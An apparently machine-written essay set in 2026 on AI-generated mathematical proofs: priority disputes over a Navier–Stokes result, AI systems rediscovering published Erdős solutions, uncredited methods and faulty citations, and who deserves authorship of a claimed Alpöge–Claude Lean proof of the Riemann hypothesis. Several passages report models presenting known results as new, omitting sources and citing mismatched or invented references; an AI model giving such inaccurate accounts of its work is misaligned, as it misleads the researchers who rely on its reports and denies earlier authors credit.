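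There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the drafts, and the proof itself is some evidence that it did not. Both methods rely on small, fast waves that a slower flow amplifies. In the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Tao (2026) describes it, the waves hardly affect the slower flow and then become the next stage of the blow-up. In OpenAI's proof, the vortex blows up, and the waves are included because they affect the slower flow. OpenAI's manuscript credits that use of waves to other work on the Euler equations. A model that had used the pair's drafts would more likely have produced something closer to them, though it could have taken only the general idea and changed the rest.

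Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because of the force. Almost nobody else he knew of was working on that route, and he did not think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement. This is weaker evidence than it must have seemed on the phone, because statements C and D mention the force explicitly, and OpenAI says it gave them to separate groups of agents as a matter of course. Experts ignored the force out of habit, which would not affect a model told to prove statement C.

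The timing leaves more room for doubt. If the Euler agents started with the others, they finished on September 3 or 4, and OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster was writing to the company on those days, and by his account news of the pair's progress had already reached it. Bubeck says that Alpöge had also contacted an OpenAI employee, unprompted, that Wednesday. OpenAI's explanation, that the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes look promising, is reasonable, but a tip about which problem the pair had been working on would have led to the same decision. The dated prompts and the staff's messages from those two days would show which of these led to the decision. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, so it could presumably show them to an outside reviewer too.

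Researchers fairly often work on the same problem independently. On the night that Buckmaster posted his statement, three other researchers released a candidate for an Euler blow-up without a force, which they had found with a neural network but not yet proved. Tao (2026) called the timing a sheer coincidence. OpenAI, however, started when it did because of a rumor about Buckmaster and Alpöge, by its own account.

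On the public evidence, OpenAI's agents probably found their argument without Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. They were less independent of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose public papers had made a blow-up with a smooth force look achievable. OpenAI can cite those papers. The rumor that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes was false and contained no mathematics, so it is harder to say what OpenAI owes them for it. The custom of crediting announced results doesn't apply, because the pair had not announced anything.

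## How AI-generated proofs treat the human work they draw on

OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes manuscript did not cite Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, whose work came first, and other AI-generated papers have made similar omissions. Sometimes a model presents a known result as new. It may also use a method without naming whoever devised it, or cite a work that does not exist or does not support the claim. A correct proof can have all of these faults.

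### Why a model can lose track of a source

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, or weights, until the model predicts text well. Each paper in the training data changes many weights slightly, and millions of other documents change the same weights. The finished model therefore contains no record of what it learned from each document. Researchers can estimate how much a document influenced an output, but for large models the estimates are rough and require a lot of computation.

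If a model searches the web while it works, its log can show which papers it opened, but it cannot rule out that an idea came from a paper in the training data.

The reference list for an AI-generated proof often comes after the argument. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, on a 50-year-old problem about networks, attributes the proof to the model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the write-up to Codex, running a different version of the model. For the ten results of August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people and the model prepared the manuscripts after the model had found the arguments. References chosen at that stage are works that look relevant to the finished proof, but the idea may have come from somewhere else. Human authors often write their references last too, but they remember some of what they read.

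### Erdős problems that somebody had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems in his papers and talks. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects them. On this site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution and not found one.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of these open problems. The model had actually found ten solutions already in print. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil took it down, according to Slashdot.

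Finding the solutions was still useful, because mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on the site's problems that somebody had already solved. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list the ten problems and ten more on which the model found published partial progress. At the time, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

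In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research system built on the company's Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked as open on the list. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians graded 200 of them and found the other 12 too ambiguous to grade.

| Outcome | Answers |
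|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

In five of the nine published cases, Aletheia identified the earlier solution. In the other four, it worked out an answer itself, and people later found an earlier solution. Those four were half of the eight correct answers that Aletheia worked out itself.

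The team at one point counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched the literature, consulted outside experts and heard from readers of the first posted version. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey published that summer, still gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight published ones.

One of the rediscoveries concerns the central binomial coefficients 2, 6, 20, 70, 252, 924 and so on, which run down the middle of Pascal's triangle. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of different coefficients to be equal. Aletheia found infinitely many. In its smallest example, the third, fourth and 50th coefficients have the same product as the second, sixth and 49th, because the 50th is 3.96 times the 49th and 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 6 × 924 = 5,544. The problem turned out to be essentially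 a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. They consider this very likely in the AI system Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1089, which asks how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances. Bannai and Bannai had answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's log contains many mentions of the paper's sequel but no record of Aletheia opening the paper itself.

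Problem 935 is evidence that a model can also repeat someone's work without having seen it. Aletheia used the same construction that Wouter van Doorn had posted on Bloom's site on November 20, 2025. According to the log, Aletheia had not opened the page, and the comment was too recent to be in the training data. The argument is about as hard as a graduate exercise, so two solvers could easily find it independently.

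These figures probably overstate how often AI models rediscover known results in general. Feng and colleagues think none of their four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that people may have found such easy answers before without bothering to publish them. A published solution to a famous problem is unlikely to go unnoticed, so the bigger danger with those problems is that a new proof will use somebody's method without crediting them.

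### Uncredited methods and faulty references

The most careful study of uncredited methods is about computer science rather than mathematics. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents. They generated 36 new proposals with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took the other 14 documents from examples that earlier researchers had showcased. The experts scored each document from 1 (entirely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

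Gupta and Pruthi counted a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm it, which they did in 12 of the 50 cases (24%). The count rises to 18 (36%) if it includes cases where the authors could not be reached. Five of the 14 showpieces were among the confirmed cases.

These percentages do not apply to mathematical proofs. The documents were mostly proposals, the model dates from 2024, and the experts judged no human-written proposals for comparison. An expert told to look for plagiarism in 50 human-written proposals would presumably find some too.

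The study's findings about automatic checks are more relevant to proofs. The system that generated the proposals searched a database of papers and had a model compare each proposal with the ten most similar. This check rejected only about 1% of proposals, and every document that scored 5 had passed it. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write proposals that disguised the methods of 480 published papers. They found the available detectors inadequate, even though each of these proposals drew on only one paper.

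For mathematics, the evidence is mostly experts' reports. In June 2026, paid graders met at Harvard to assess AI solutions to ten research problems in a test called First Proof. Together, the models solved six or seven. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said that many citations were missing and that "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

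Two of OpenAI's ten August results drew more specific complaints. One improved the limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. The first new idea claimed in its manuscript was to apply the Mellin transform, a standard mathematical tool, to the functions that give such limits. But Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, points out that a section of a 2016 paper had already done this. A Google search for the relevant terms returned the 2016 paper as the top result, though an hour later OpenAI's own posting ranked above it.

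Miller suggested that OpenAI may have been careless, or that its model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right citations. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Miller also accused the company of deliberately ignoring others' work. Carelessness is the more likely explanation, because a company trying to hide a source would be unlikely to choose one that anyone could find in a minute.

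The other complaint was about the non-sofic group. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute these properly in the manuscript, and blamed the publicity. The announcement originally said there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade, wording that OpenAI later corrected. OpenAI told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

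Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of the references in a company's release. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of the August results and found no unresolved, confirmed substantive errors, but they were studying whether the mathematics was correct. The French site Developpez reported in *« De la pure folie »* that critics also complained of gaps in the October release's attributions.

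A real reference that does not fit the claim takes longer to catch than an invented one, because somebody has to read it, but invented references get the most attention. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes an automated audit of one AI-written machine-learning paper. All nine references existed, but the paper gave the wrong year for one, misdescribed a method when citing another, and credited a survey with a classification that the survey did not make.

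An audit may not settle whether an AI-written proof's citations are genuine. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) covers eight such proofs, one of which gave the mathematician Ravenel the wrong initial. The audit could not determine whether this was a typing error, a different person or an invented source. The checking software also marked a genuine reference as verified after wrongly matching it to a paper on gravitational waves whose author had the same surname.

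### What a proof owes to earlier mathematicians

People disagree over what AI-generated proofs should acknowledge, though hardly anyone disputes that the proofs rest on structures people built, as Caraiani said of the Riemann proof. A Slashdot commenter makes the usual reply to critics, that all mathematicians build on others' work, and gives the example of Wiles, whose proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew on half a dozen fields. But Wiles cited the people he drew on, so his example also supports the critics.

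A better reply is that everyone absorbs ideas they can no longer trace, and that common knowledge needs no citation. One of the August results was about playing many copies of a quantum game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen was gratified that the proof started where Yuen's own paper had left off. The proof then used techniques that Yuen thought specialists in neighboring fields probably knew "in some collective fashion". Yuen's earlier paper is easy to cite, but there may be no particular person to credit for the techniques.

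The cycle double cover proof is a good test of both replies because Bloom traced its core ideas to a particular paper. The conjecture is that every network in which no single edge is the only link between two parts has a collection of loops that covers each edge exactly twice.

OpenAI's proof first reduces the problem to networks with three edges at every point. A theorem from the 1970s makes it possible to label each edge with three binary digits, not all zero, so that the labels at any point have an even number of 1s in each position. The proof then replaces each label with a pair of strings that differ exactly where the label has a 1. For example, if the labels at a point are 001, 010 and 011, the pairs could be {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}. Each string that appears at a point is on exactly two of its edges, so all the edges whose pairs contain a given string form loops. Each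 edge has two strings, so the loops cover it twice. The hard part is making sure both ends of every edge get the same pair, which the proof does with linear algebra.

In 1983, Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger used the same kind of labels to cover every edge exactly four times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, Bloom called the new proof very nice and suspected that its key step was a small, counterintuitive twist in the labeling. But he traced the core ideas back to at least the 1983 paper, which OpenAI did not cite, so a reader might think the model had invented the whole strategy. Bloom called this a frequent issue with AI-generated proofs.

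The argument that common knowledge needs no citation fails here. OpenAI's paper has ten references, including two for the 1970s theorem, which specialists know at least as well as the 1983 result. It also cites a private letter from 1987 as a source for the conjecture. A paper that gives references for standard facts should also give one for its strategy. OpenAI's paper cites a 1985 survey by Jaeger, one of the three authors, for the background, some simpler cases and the reduction to networks with three edges at every point, but not for the strategy.

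Miller's case is similar. Anyone may use the Mellin transform without a citation, but only a few people had thought to use it on those functions.

The reply about absorbed ideas is stronger, because nobody knows how the 1983 idea got into the proof. Bloom doubted that the model had come up with it alone, since models usually begin by searching for related papers. But OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* allowed searches only for background and standard theorems, not for a solution. The model could have found the idea in a paper during the run, learned it in training, or reinvented it.

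That uncertainty is a reason not to accuse anyone of knowingly taking the idea, but the proof should still cite the 1983 paper. A human author who had reinvented the strategy would cite that paper once a referee pointed it out. OpenAI could have asked a specialist before publishing. The model took under an hour to produce the proof, so a few days of checking the literature would not have delayed publication much.

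A model learns from the work of far more people than a proof can easily cite. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, ask whether the citation system can cope with hundreds or thousands of "hidden" contributors, or whether citing the model is enough. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also raises the issue of attributing results from proprietary models. Citing the model helps describe how the work was done but gives no credit to the people it learned from. Naming everyone in the training data would be impossible and would not help much. A workable rule would be to cite whatever a specialist would recognize as the source of a main step, regardless of how the model arrived at that step.

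AI developers argue that training on copyrighted work is "fair use" under American law. Even if courts agree, that only permits the copying and does not affect the custom of crediting ideas.

People who use AI can follow the old customs for giving credit without much trouble. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*, a mathematician describes spending over two years searching for a particular object with collaborators. A colleague, Aluna Rizzoli, then found it with an OpenAI model and 43 hours of computing, and invited the others to write a joint paper.

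### Finding the sources

The obvious remedy is to search the literature before announcing a result. Models are good at this. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Igor Pak of UCLA says that ChatGPT is "fantastic in finding the right references" and can find connections that Google Scholar misses. A company could forbid a model to look for existing solutions while it works, then have another model look for them afterwards.

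People still have to judge what the search turns up. Feng and colleagues found this the longest and hardest part of the project, harder than checking the proofs. They held back their results until they had finished, and accepted losing priority on some problems that other groups solved in the meantime. A company racing its competitors may be less willing to do that.

Public databases save others from repeating the search for earlier proofs. Tao set up a wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős problems and separates new solutions from those already in the literature. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, dropped a question in group theory after a review found its answer in the literature.

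A database of AI-generated literature reports can also mislead. Tao had helped start an effort to post such reports on an open-problem site. Klowden and Tao found that later searches relied on them as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything the first search had missed. A note that nobody has found a solution should therefore include the date and method of the search.

Experts can also review the references directly. In May 2026, when OpenAI announced its disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances, it published remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposes a public site where mathematicians would examine, correct and attribute AI-generated results. The site would help if specialists took part, but they would be doing unpaid work for the companies.

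### What a formal proof records

A Lean proof records what it uses much more exactly than an ordinary paper does. It refers by name to every definition and theorem it relies on, and software can trace those references back to the axioms. A missing dependency would stop the proof from compiling.

Lean records which theorems a proof depends on, but not where its ideas came from. The earlier proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor uses the fact that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c, and Lean records the library lemma for that fact. The proof also uses the idea of passing to smaller and smaller divisors, which is in Euclid's *Elements*. Lean does not record Euclid because this idea is a way of arranging the steps, not a theorem that the proof can import.

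The source of a borrowed lemma can also go unrecorded. If a model re-proves a lemma from a 1983 paper in its own files, Lean lists it as part of the new project. The programmer can cite the paper in a comment, but Lean ignores comments and accepts the file without one. Feng and colleagues also conclude that formal verification does not help find earlier solutions or prevent subconscious plagiarism.

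Some AI systems also record their search. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes one that links each final theorem to the intermediate results and changes of goal that led to it. Mathematicians can use this record to follow how the system reached its answer. But the record covers only the run itself, so it cannot trace ideas the model learned in training.

Lean's record is most useful for crediting the volunteers who built Mathlib. Mathlib's files normally name their authors, so a program could list the people whose files a proof depends on. The Riemann release could include such a list, although Mathlib's license does not require one. Most of the people listed would have translated known mathematics into Lean, which is a real contribution but different from discovering it.

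A list crediting only the people whose files a proof imports would be incomplete. Models presumably learned much of their Lean from Mathlib, since it is the largest body of mathematics in the language. A model can copy a way of arguing from a Mathlib file that its proof never imports, and the list would omit the volunteer who wrote that file.

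## Who is named as the author of an AI-generated proof

Authorship normally goes to people who contributed to a result and will take responsibility for it. Volunteers who wrote the Mathlib files a proof imports might expect an acknowledgment, but not authorship. The model that found an AI-generated proof can't take responsibility for it, and the people who could may have contributed little. In 2026, companies and mathematicians handled this differently from one result to the next.

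### Title pages in 2026

In May, OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about *n* points in the plane. He expected the number of pairs exactly one unit apart to grow only barely faster than *n*, however the points were arranged. OpenAI published the disproof as its own paper. Bloom and the other outside mathematicians put their remarks in a separate commentary, so they could explain the proof under their own names without appearing to have found it.

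In July, Alpöge announced on X that an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map. The determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes it. The counterexample has determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

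Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem. Her article credits the model in its first sentence and later refers to "Alpöge's result". The byline mattered less than usual here because anyone can check the counterexample by calculation, without relying on the person who posted it.

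An October paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams looks much more conventional. It refutes two standard assumptions in computer science. One was that deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, a problem called 3SUM, requires about *n*² steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network requires about *n*³ steps. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

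The two academics, not the model, are named as the authors. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explains that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that the two of them simplified and strengthened it. Their revisions are a significant contribution by the American Mathematical Society's standard, so they qualify as authors. But a reader who sees only their names will probably credit them with the original refutation too.

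Anthropic has come closer to treating a model as an author. In August, Claude found a result about the zeta function, the function at the center of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes the paper as written by Claude. In November, Anthropic posted its Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) describes that proof as credited to a Claude model.

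Ben Green of Oxford put his name to a proof he worked out in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, but added that "no human originality is claimed", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. OpenAI's October release had included a longer proof of the same result, that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These zeros are hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Others used models to shorten Green's proof further, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, got it down to three pages.

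### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The November 20 release consisted of 14 archive files of Lean code and a four-page note signed by Alpöge, with no conventional title page. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the note, which is the main evidence of who did what.

The work began with a proof about Landau–Siegel zeros that OpenAI, a rival, released on October 6. Alpöge recognized its argument as a weak form of a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969. Stepanov was working on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. It concerns how many solutions certain equations have.

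Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most ten solutions. More repetition gives a better bound. OpenAI's argument had no repetition, or "multiplicity". Mathematicians normally detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

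Alpöge also had a new and very simple proof of the finite analogue. He planned to combine its ideas with Stepanov's and carry both over to the whole numbers. By his account, he guided the work to the right setting, and Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in terms of a sum over the prime powers up to a number *X*, in which each power of a prime *p* counts as log *p*. The sum is close to *X*, and the hypothesis is that the error is never much larger than √*X*. To replace the missing repeated zeros, Alpöge and Claude looked at theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would stand in for one more repetition. Claude suggested using √*X* lifts, or a thousand in a row for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this single line to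 make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that there were tens of such moments.

He openly acknowledged that he had mastered little of the later argument. He knows little about the kind of symmetric functions it depends on, and he was paraphrasing a machine-written summary for the parts in which Claude was the expert. The proof was finished late on Sunday, November 15, or early the next morning, less than six weeks after OpenAI's release.

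Claude also wrote the argument out in prose, which took more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge found that the first theorem began by observing that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He judged the document unfit to post and released only the Lean code, promising to write a proper paper once he understood the proof better. In his note, he thanked 17 people by name, most without saying what they did, and left fuller acknowledgments for that paper. He also praised the people at OpenAI who had chosen to include the Landau–Siegel argument.

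*黎曼猜想被AI证明了？* (韩, 2026), a report for *China Science Daily*, pointed out that Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq the day before the announcement. Alpöge called the timing horrible and denied a commercial motive. The listing still matters in judging his account, because Anthropic profits when its model gets the credit. On the other hand, he gave away much of the credit, and most people who had just proved the Riemann hypothesis would want more of it for themselves. Neither consideration can replace the prompts and outputs, which the release did not include. Even the timeline is one that Claude compiled after a search.

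### Who got the credit in public

Alpöge said, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof", which presents him as the discoverer and Claude as a companion in the work. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, they called it "Alpöge's proof", congratulated him on the achievement, and did not mention Claude at all. Their job was to check that the proof was correct, regardless of where it came from, but a reader could take their statement as a verdict on authorship.

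Mathematicians who checked the code divided the credit more evenly. Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge/Claude proof", with the names in alphabetical order, as is customary in mathematics. Breitner, who wrote one of the checking programs, calls it an AI-written proof that Alpöge published. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude therefore helped test its own proof, although the checking programs determined whether it passed.

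Press reports have credited AI-generated proofs variously to mathematicians, AI and a company. For the Riemann hypothesis, the headline of an opinion piece by Yates (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, identifies the claimant by profession and employer. TechSpot's headline, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, mentions no person, and the summary of Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes the problem as "solved with artificial intelligence". Kanjilal (2026), in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, wrote that Alpöge solved it using Claude. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) credits AI in its headline, but its text credits Alpöge, using an unreleased version of Claude. For the Navier–Stokes proof, where no single mathematician stood out, Scientific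 American had named the company as the solver.

"Solved it using Claude" is the least accurate of these descriptions because it makes Claude sound like a calculator. "Fallen to AI" leaves out six weeks of guidance. Mowshowitz's headline, which includes both names and puts Claude first, fits Alpöge's account best.

The same question arose, on a smaller scale, with the 76,000-line version. Rubinstein credits Luke Sernau "with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, wrote that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof. By November 26, six checking programs had accepted the shorter version. Shortening a proof this much usually takes some understanding of it, so the work deserves credit separate from credit for the theorem.

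### What journals and arXiv require

No journal following the standard rules could have listed Claude as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers, stated in February 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. AI tools also can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. People who use AI must disclose which tool they used and how, and they remain responsible for the whole paper, including the parts the tool produced.

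Leading mathematics journals mostly take their rules from their publishers. Springer Nature, which publishes *Inventiones Mathematicae*, does not accept language models as authors because they cannot be held accountable for the work. It asks authors to document their use of a model in the paper but exempts copy editing. Elsevier, which publishes *Advances in Mathematics*, also bars AI authors and asks for a separate declaration of AI use before the references. arXiv, which adopted a similar policy in January 2023, tells authors to report any significant use of AI and not to list the model as an author. It holds everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced.

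These rules are about accountability, not the model's ability. An author of a mathematical paper has to reply when somebody finds a gap in the proof, correct the attribution if an earlier paper turns up, and withdraw the result if it can't be repaired. An author who refuses loses reputation. A model has no reputation to lose in this sense, and its developer may have retired it by the time somebody finds a problem. American copyright law requires a human author for a different reason, which concerns who made the expressive choices.

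Publishers wrote these rules when people mainly used chatbots to improve their prose. The 2023 statement by the Committee on Publication Ethics lists writing, images, and the collection and analysis of data among the uses to disclose, but it does not mention proofs whose main idea came from a model. ArXiv's phrase "significant use" is broad enough to cover them. But an author can comply with a sentence such as "we used an AI model in preparing this paper", which would be true whether the model found the proof or only corrected the grammar.

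By 2026 models could do whole research projects, but the ban on AI authors remained. In the review *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) reconsidered the ban for systems that carry out research independently and concluded that it should stay, because such systems can't be held morally responsible. Pennock also rejects calling them scientists, and says the people who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what they contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

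Enforcement became stricter in May 2026, when Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. After the ban, they may post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. The penalty is for failing to check the output, not for using AI. For mathematics, the *Leiden Declaration* of June kept credit and responsibility together and made no separate arrangement for results where they belong to different parties.

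### Who answers for a proof nobody understands

Alpöge meets Pennock's duty of disclosure well, since few authors have described their own limits so openly. He guided the work, though he could not follow all of it closely. He is less able to meet the duty to answer questions. If a number theorist had asked him on November 20 why a particular chain of theta lifts behaves as it does, he would often have had to refer them to Claude.

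The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected mainly that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof or to understand it. It said this way of producing proofs seemed designed to excuse people from responsibility. It also said no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, but that claim was soon out of date, because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the same day.

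The certification also weakens the rest of the objection, because people took responsibility for the theorem. Rubinstein and Sutherland published records of their checks, and Rubinstein's include the scripts, so anyone can repeat his checks. If the theorem were false, mathematicians would know whom to ask about the mistake. With an ordinary long proof, they have to trust the author and one or two anonymous referees.

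Nobody can yet take responsibility for explaining why the theorem is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's guide shows roughly how far people had got by November 22. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright.

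Nobody takes responsibility for the attributions either, since Lean doesn't record where ideas came from and a person can't easily trace them through 17 million lines. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medalist at Tsinghua University, told 韩 that people had already thought of all the AI's methods, and that the AI had combined them and taken them a big step further. If so, there are many people to cite. Wenqiang Xu, a colleague of Yau's, was not yet sure how many original ideas of historic importance the proof contained.

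Yau expected mathematicians to understand the whole proof within five years. Most authors understand their proof before they publish it, but this one was published first, and the person who eventually takes responsibility for the explanation may not be Alpöge. De Toffoli and Duede argue that an argument is a proof only if people can share it and gain insight from it. By their definition, the Riemann hypothesis still has no proof, and the first person to write an intelligible one would have a claim to be its author.

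Mathematicians have rejected a milder claim of this kind before. In 2006, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published what their title called a complete proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. They had filled in the details of work by Grigori Perelman. Other mathematicians protested that Cao and Zhu were taking credit from him, and the two issued a revised version with Perelman's name in the title. The parallel is imperfect because Perelman understood his argument and could explain it. Still, it suggests that someone who explains the Riemann proof will get credit for the explanation but not for the theorem.

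### Whom to name

Naming the model as an author has a precedent. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a coauthor since the 1980s under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, which is Hebrew for the model number of an early machine. Zeilberger took responsibility for the papers. A similar byline for Claude would show readers at a glance that a model did much of the work. It would also advertise a commercial product on every paper, and "Claude" is an imprecise name for a series of models with very different abilities. The acknowledgments can give the exact version without presenting the model as a person.

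The present rules allow only people to be named as authors. This works well for a paper like Alman and Vassilevska Williams's, provided that readers see the explanation. It works less well when no person contributed much. Someone who types one prompt and signs the output gets credit for an argument they may not understand. Green's disclaimer is a good solution because, in one sentence, an author can accept responsibility for a text and decline credit for the ideas.

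A company named as the author can correct or withdraw a paper years later, and a court can hold it liable, so it is a better guarantor than a model. Physics experiments publish under the name of a collaboration, but they also list the members, sometimes thousands of them. A manuscript whose only author is "OpenAI", like the one on Navier–Stokes, names no individuals, so the employees who steered the agents get no credit and a reader with a question about a lemma has no specific person to write to. A byline that names both the company and a person who will answer for the mathematics would avoid most of these problems.

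Other mathematicians would rather change what credit is for. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026) of Renmin University proposes that evaluators disregard every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The author would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. Guo also wants authors to disclose which tasks they used AI for, such as searching the literature, looking for counterexamples, repairing a proof or drafting the text.

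Disclosing AI's role by function would be clearly better than including a general sentence about AI. Subtracting what a standard tool could reproduce is harder, because the remainder shrinks whenever a better model comes out. A lemma that took a student a year could count in September but no longer count by December. It is also unclear what to subtract from the Riemann proof, since a standard tool could not have reproduced Claude's part when Alpöge announced it.

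András Juhász argues in the essay on Proofs and Prompts that the aim is to enlarge public knowledge, whether people, AI or both make the discovery. A person's proof can still have additional value as a human achievement, as handcrafted products do, and the two kinds of proof can coexist. Juhász therefore proposes keeping AI-assisted discovery open instead of reserving problems for people. This makes accurate labels more important, because readers can value a proof as a human achievement only if they know that a person produced it.

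Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the "ownership culture" of priority and publication records to disappear. They want universities to judge mathematicians more by talks, discussion and mentoring. Tao has argued for less emphasis on being first and more on explaining proofs and finding the right one, and the race to simplify the Landau–Siegel proof suggests that some mathematicians have already moved in that direction. Even so, hiring committees that care less about bylines will still want to know what a candidate did.

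### Grading the Riemann proof

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a scale that rates how much of the mathematics came from AI separately from how important the result is. The scale is meant to record AI's contribution without deciding who counts as an author.

| Autonomy | Importance |
|---|---|
| H: mainly human, with AI in a secondary role | 0: negligible novelty |
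| C: people and AI both made essential contributions | 1: minor novelty |
| A: essentially autonomous | 2: publishable research |
| | 3: major advance |
| | 4: landmark breakthrough |

They also suggest publishing each result with a card showing the important prompts and outputs, so that readers can judge the rating for themselves. In their view, a rated paper still needs a human author to take responsibility for the text, so Feng is the author of a paper whose mathematics they rated A2.

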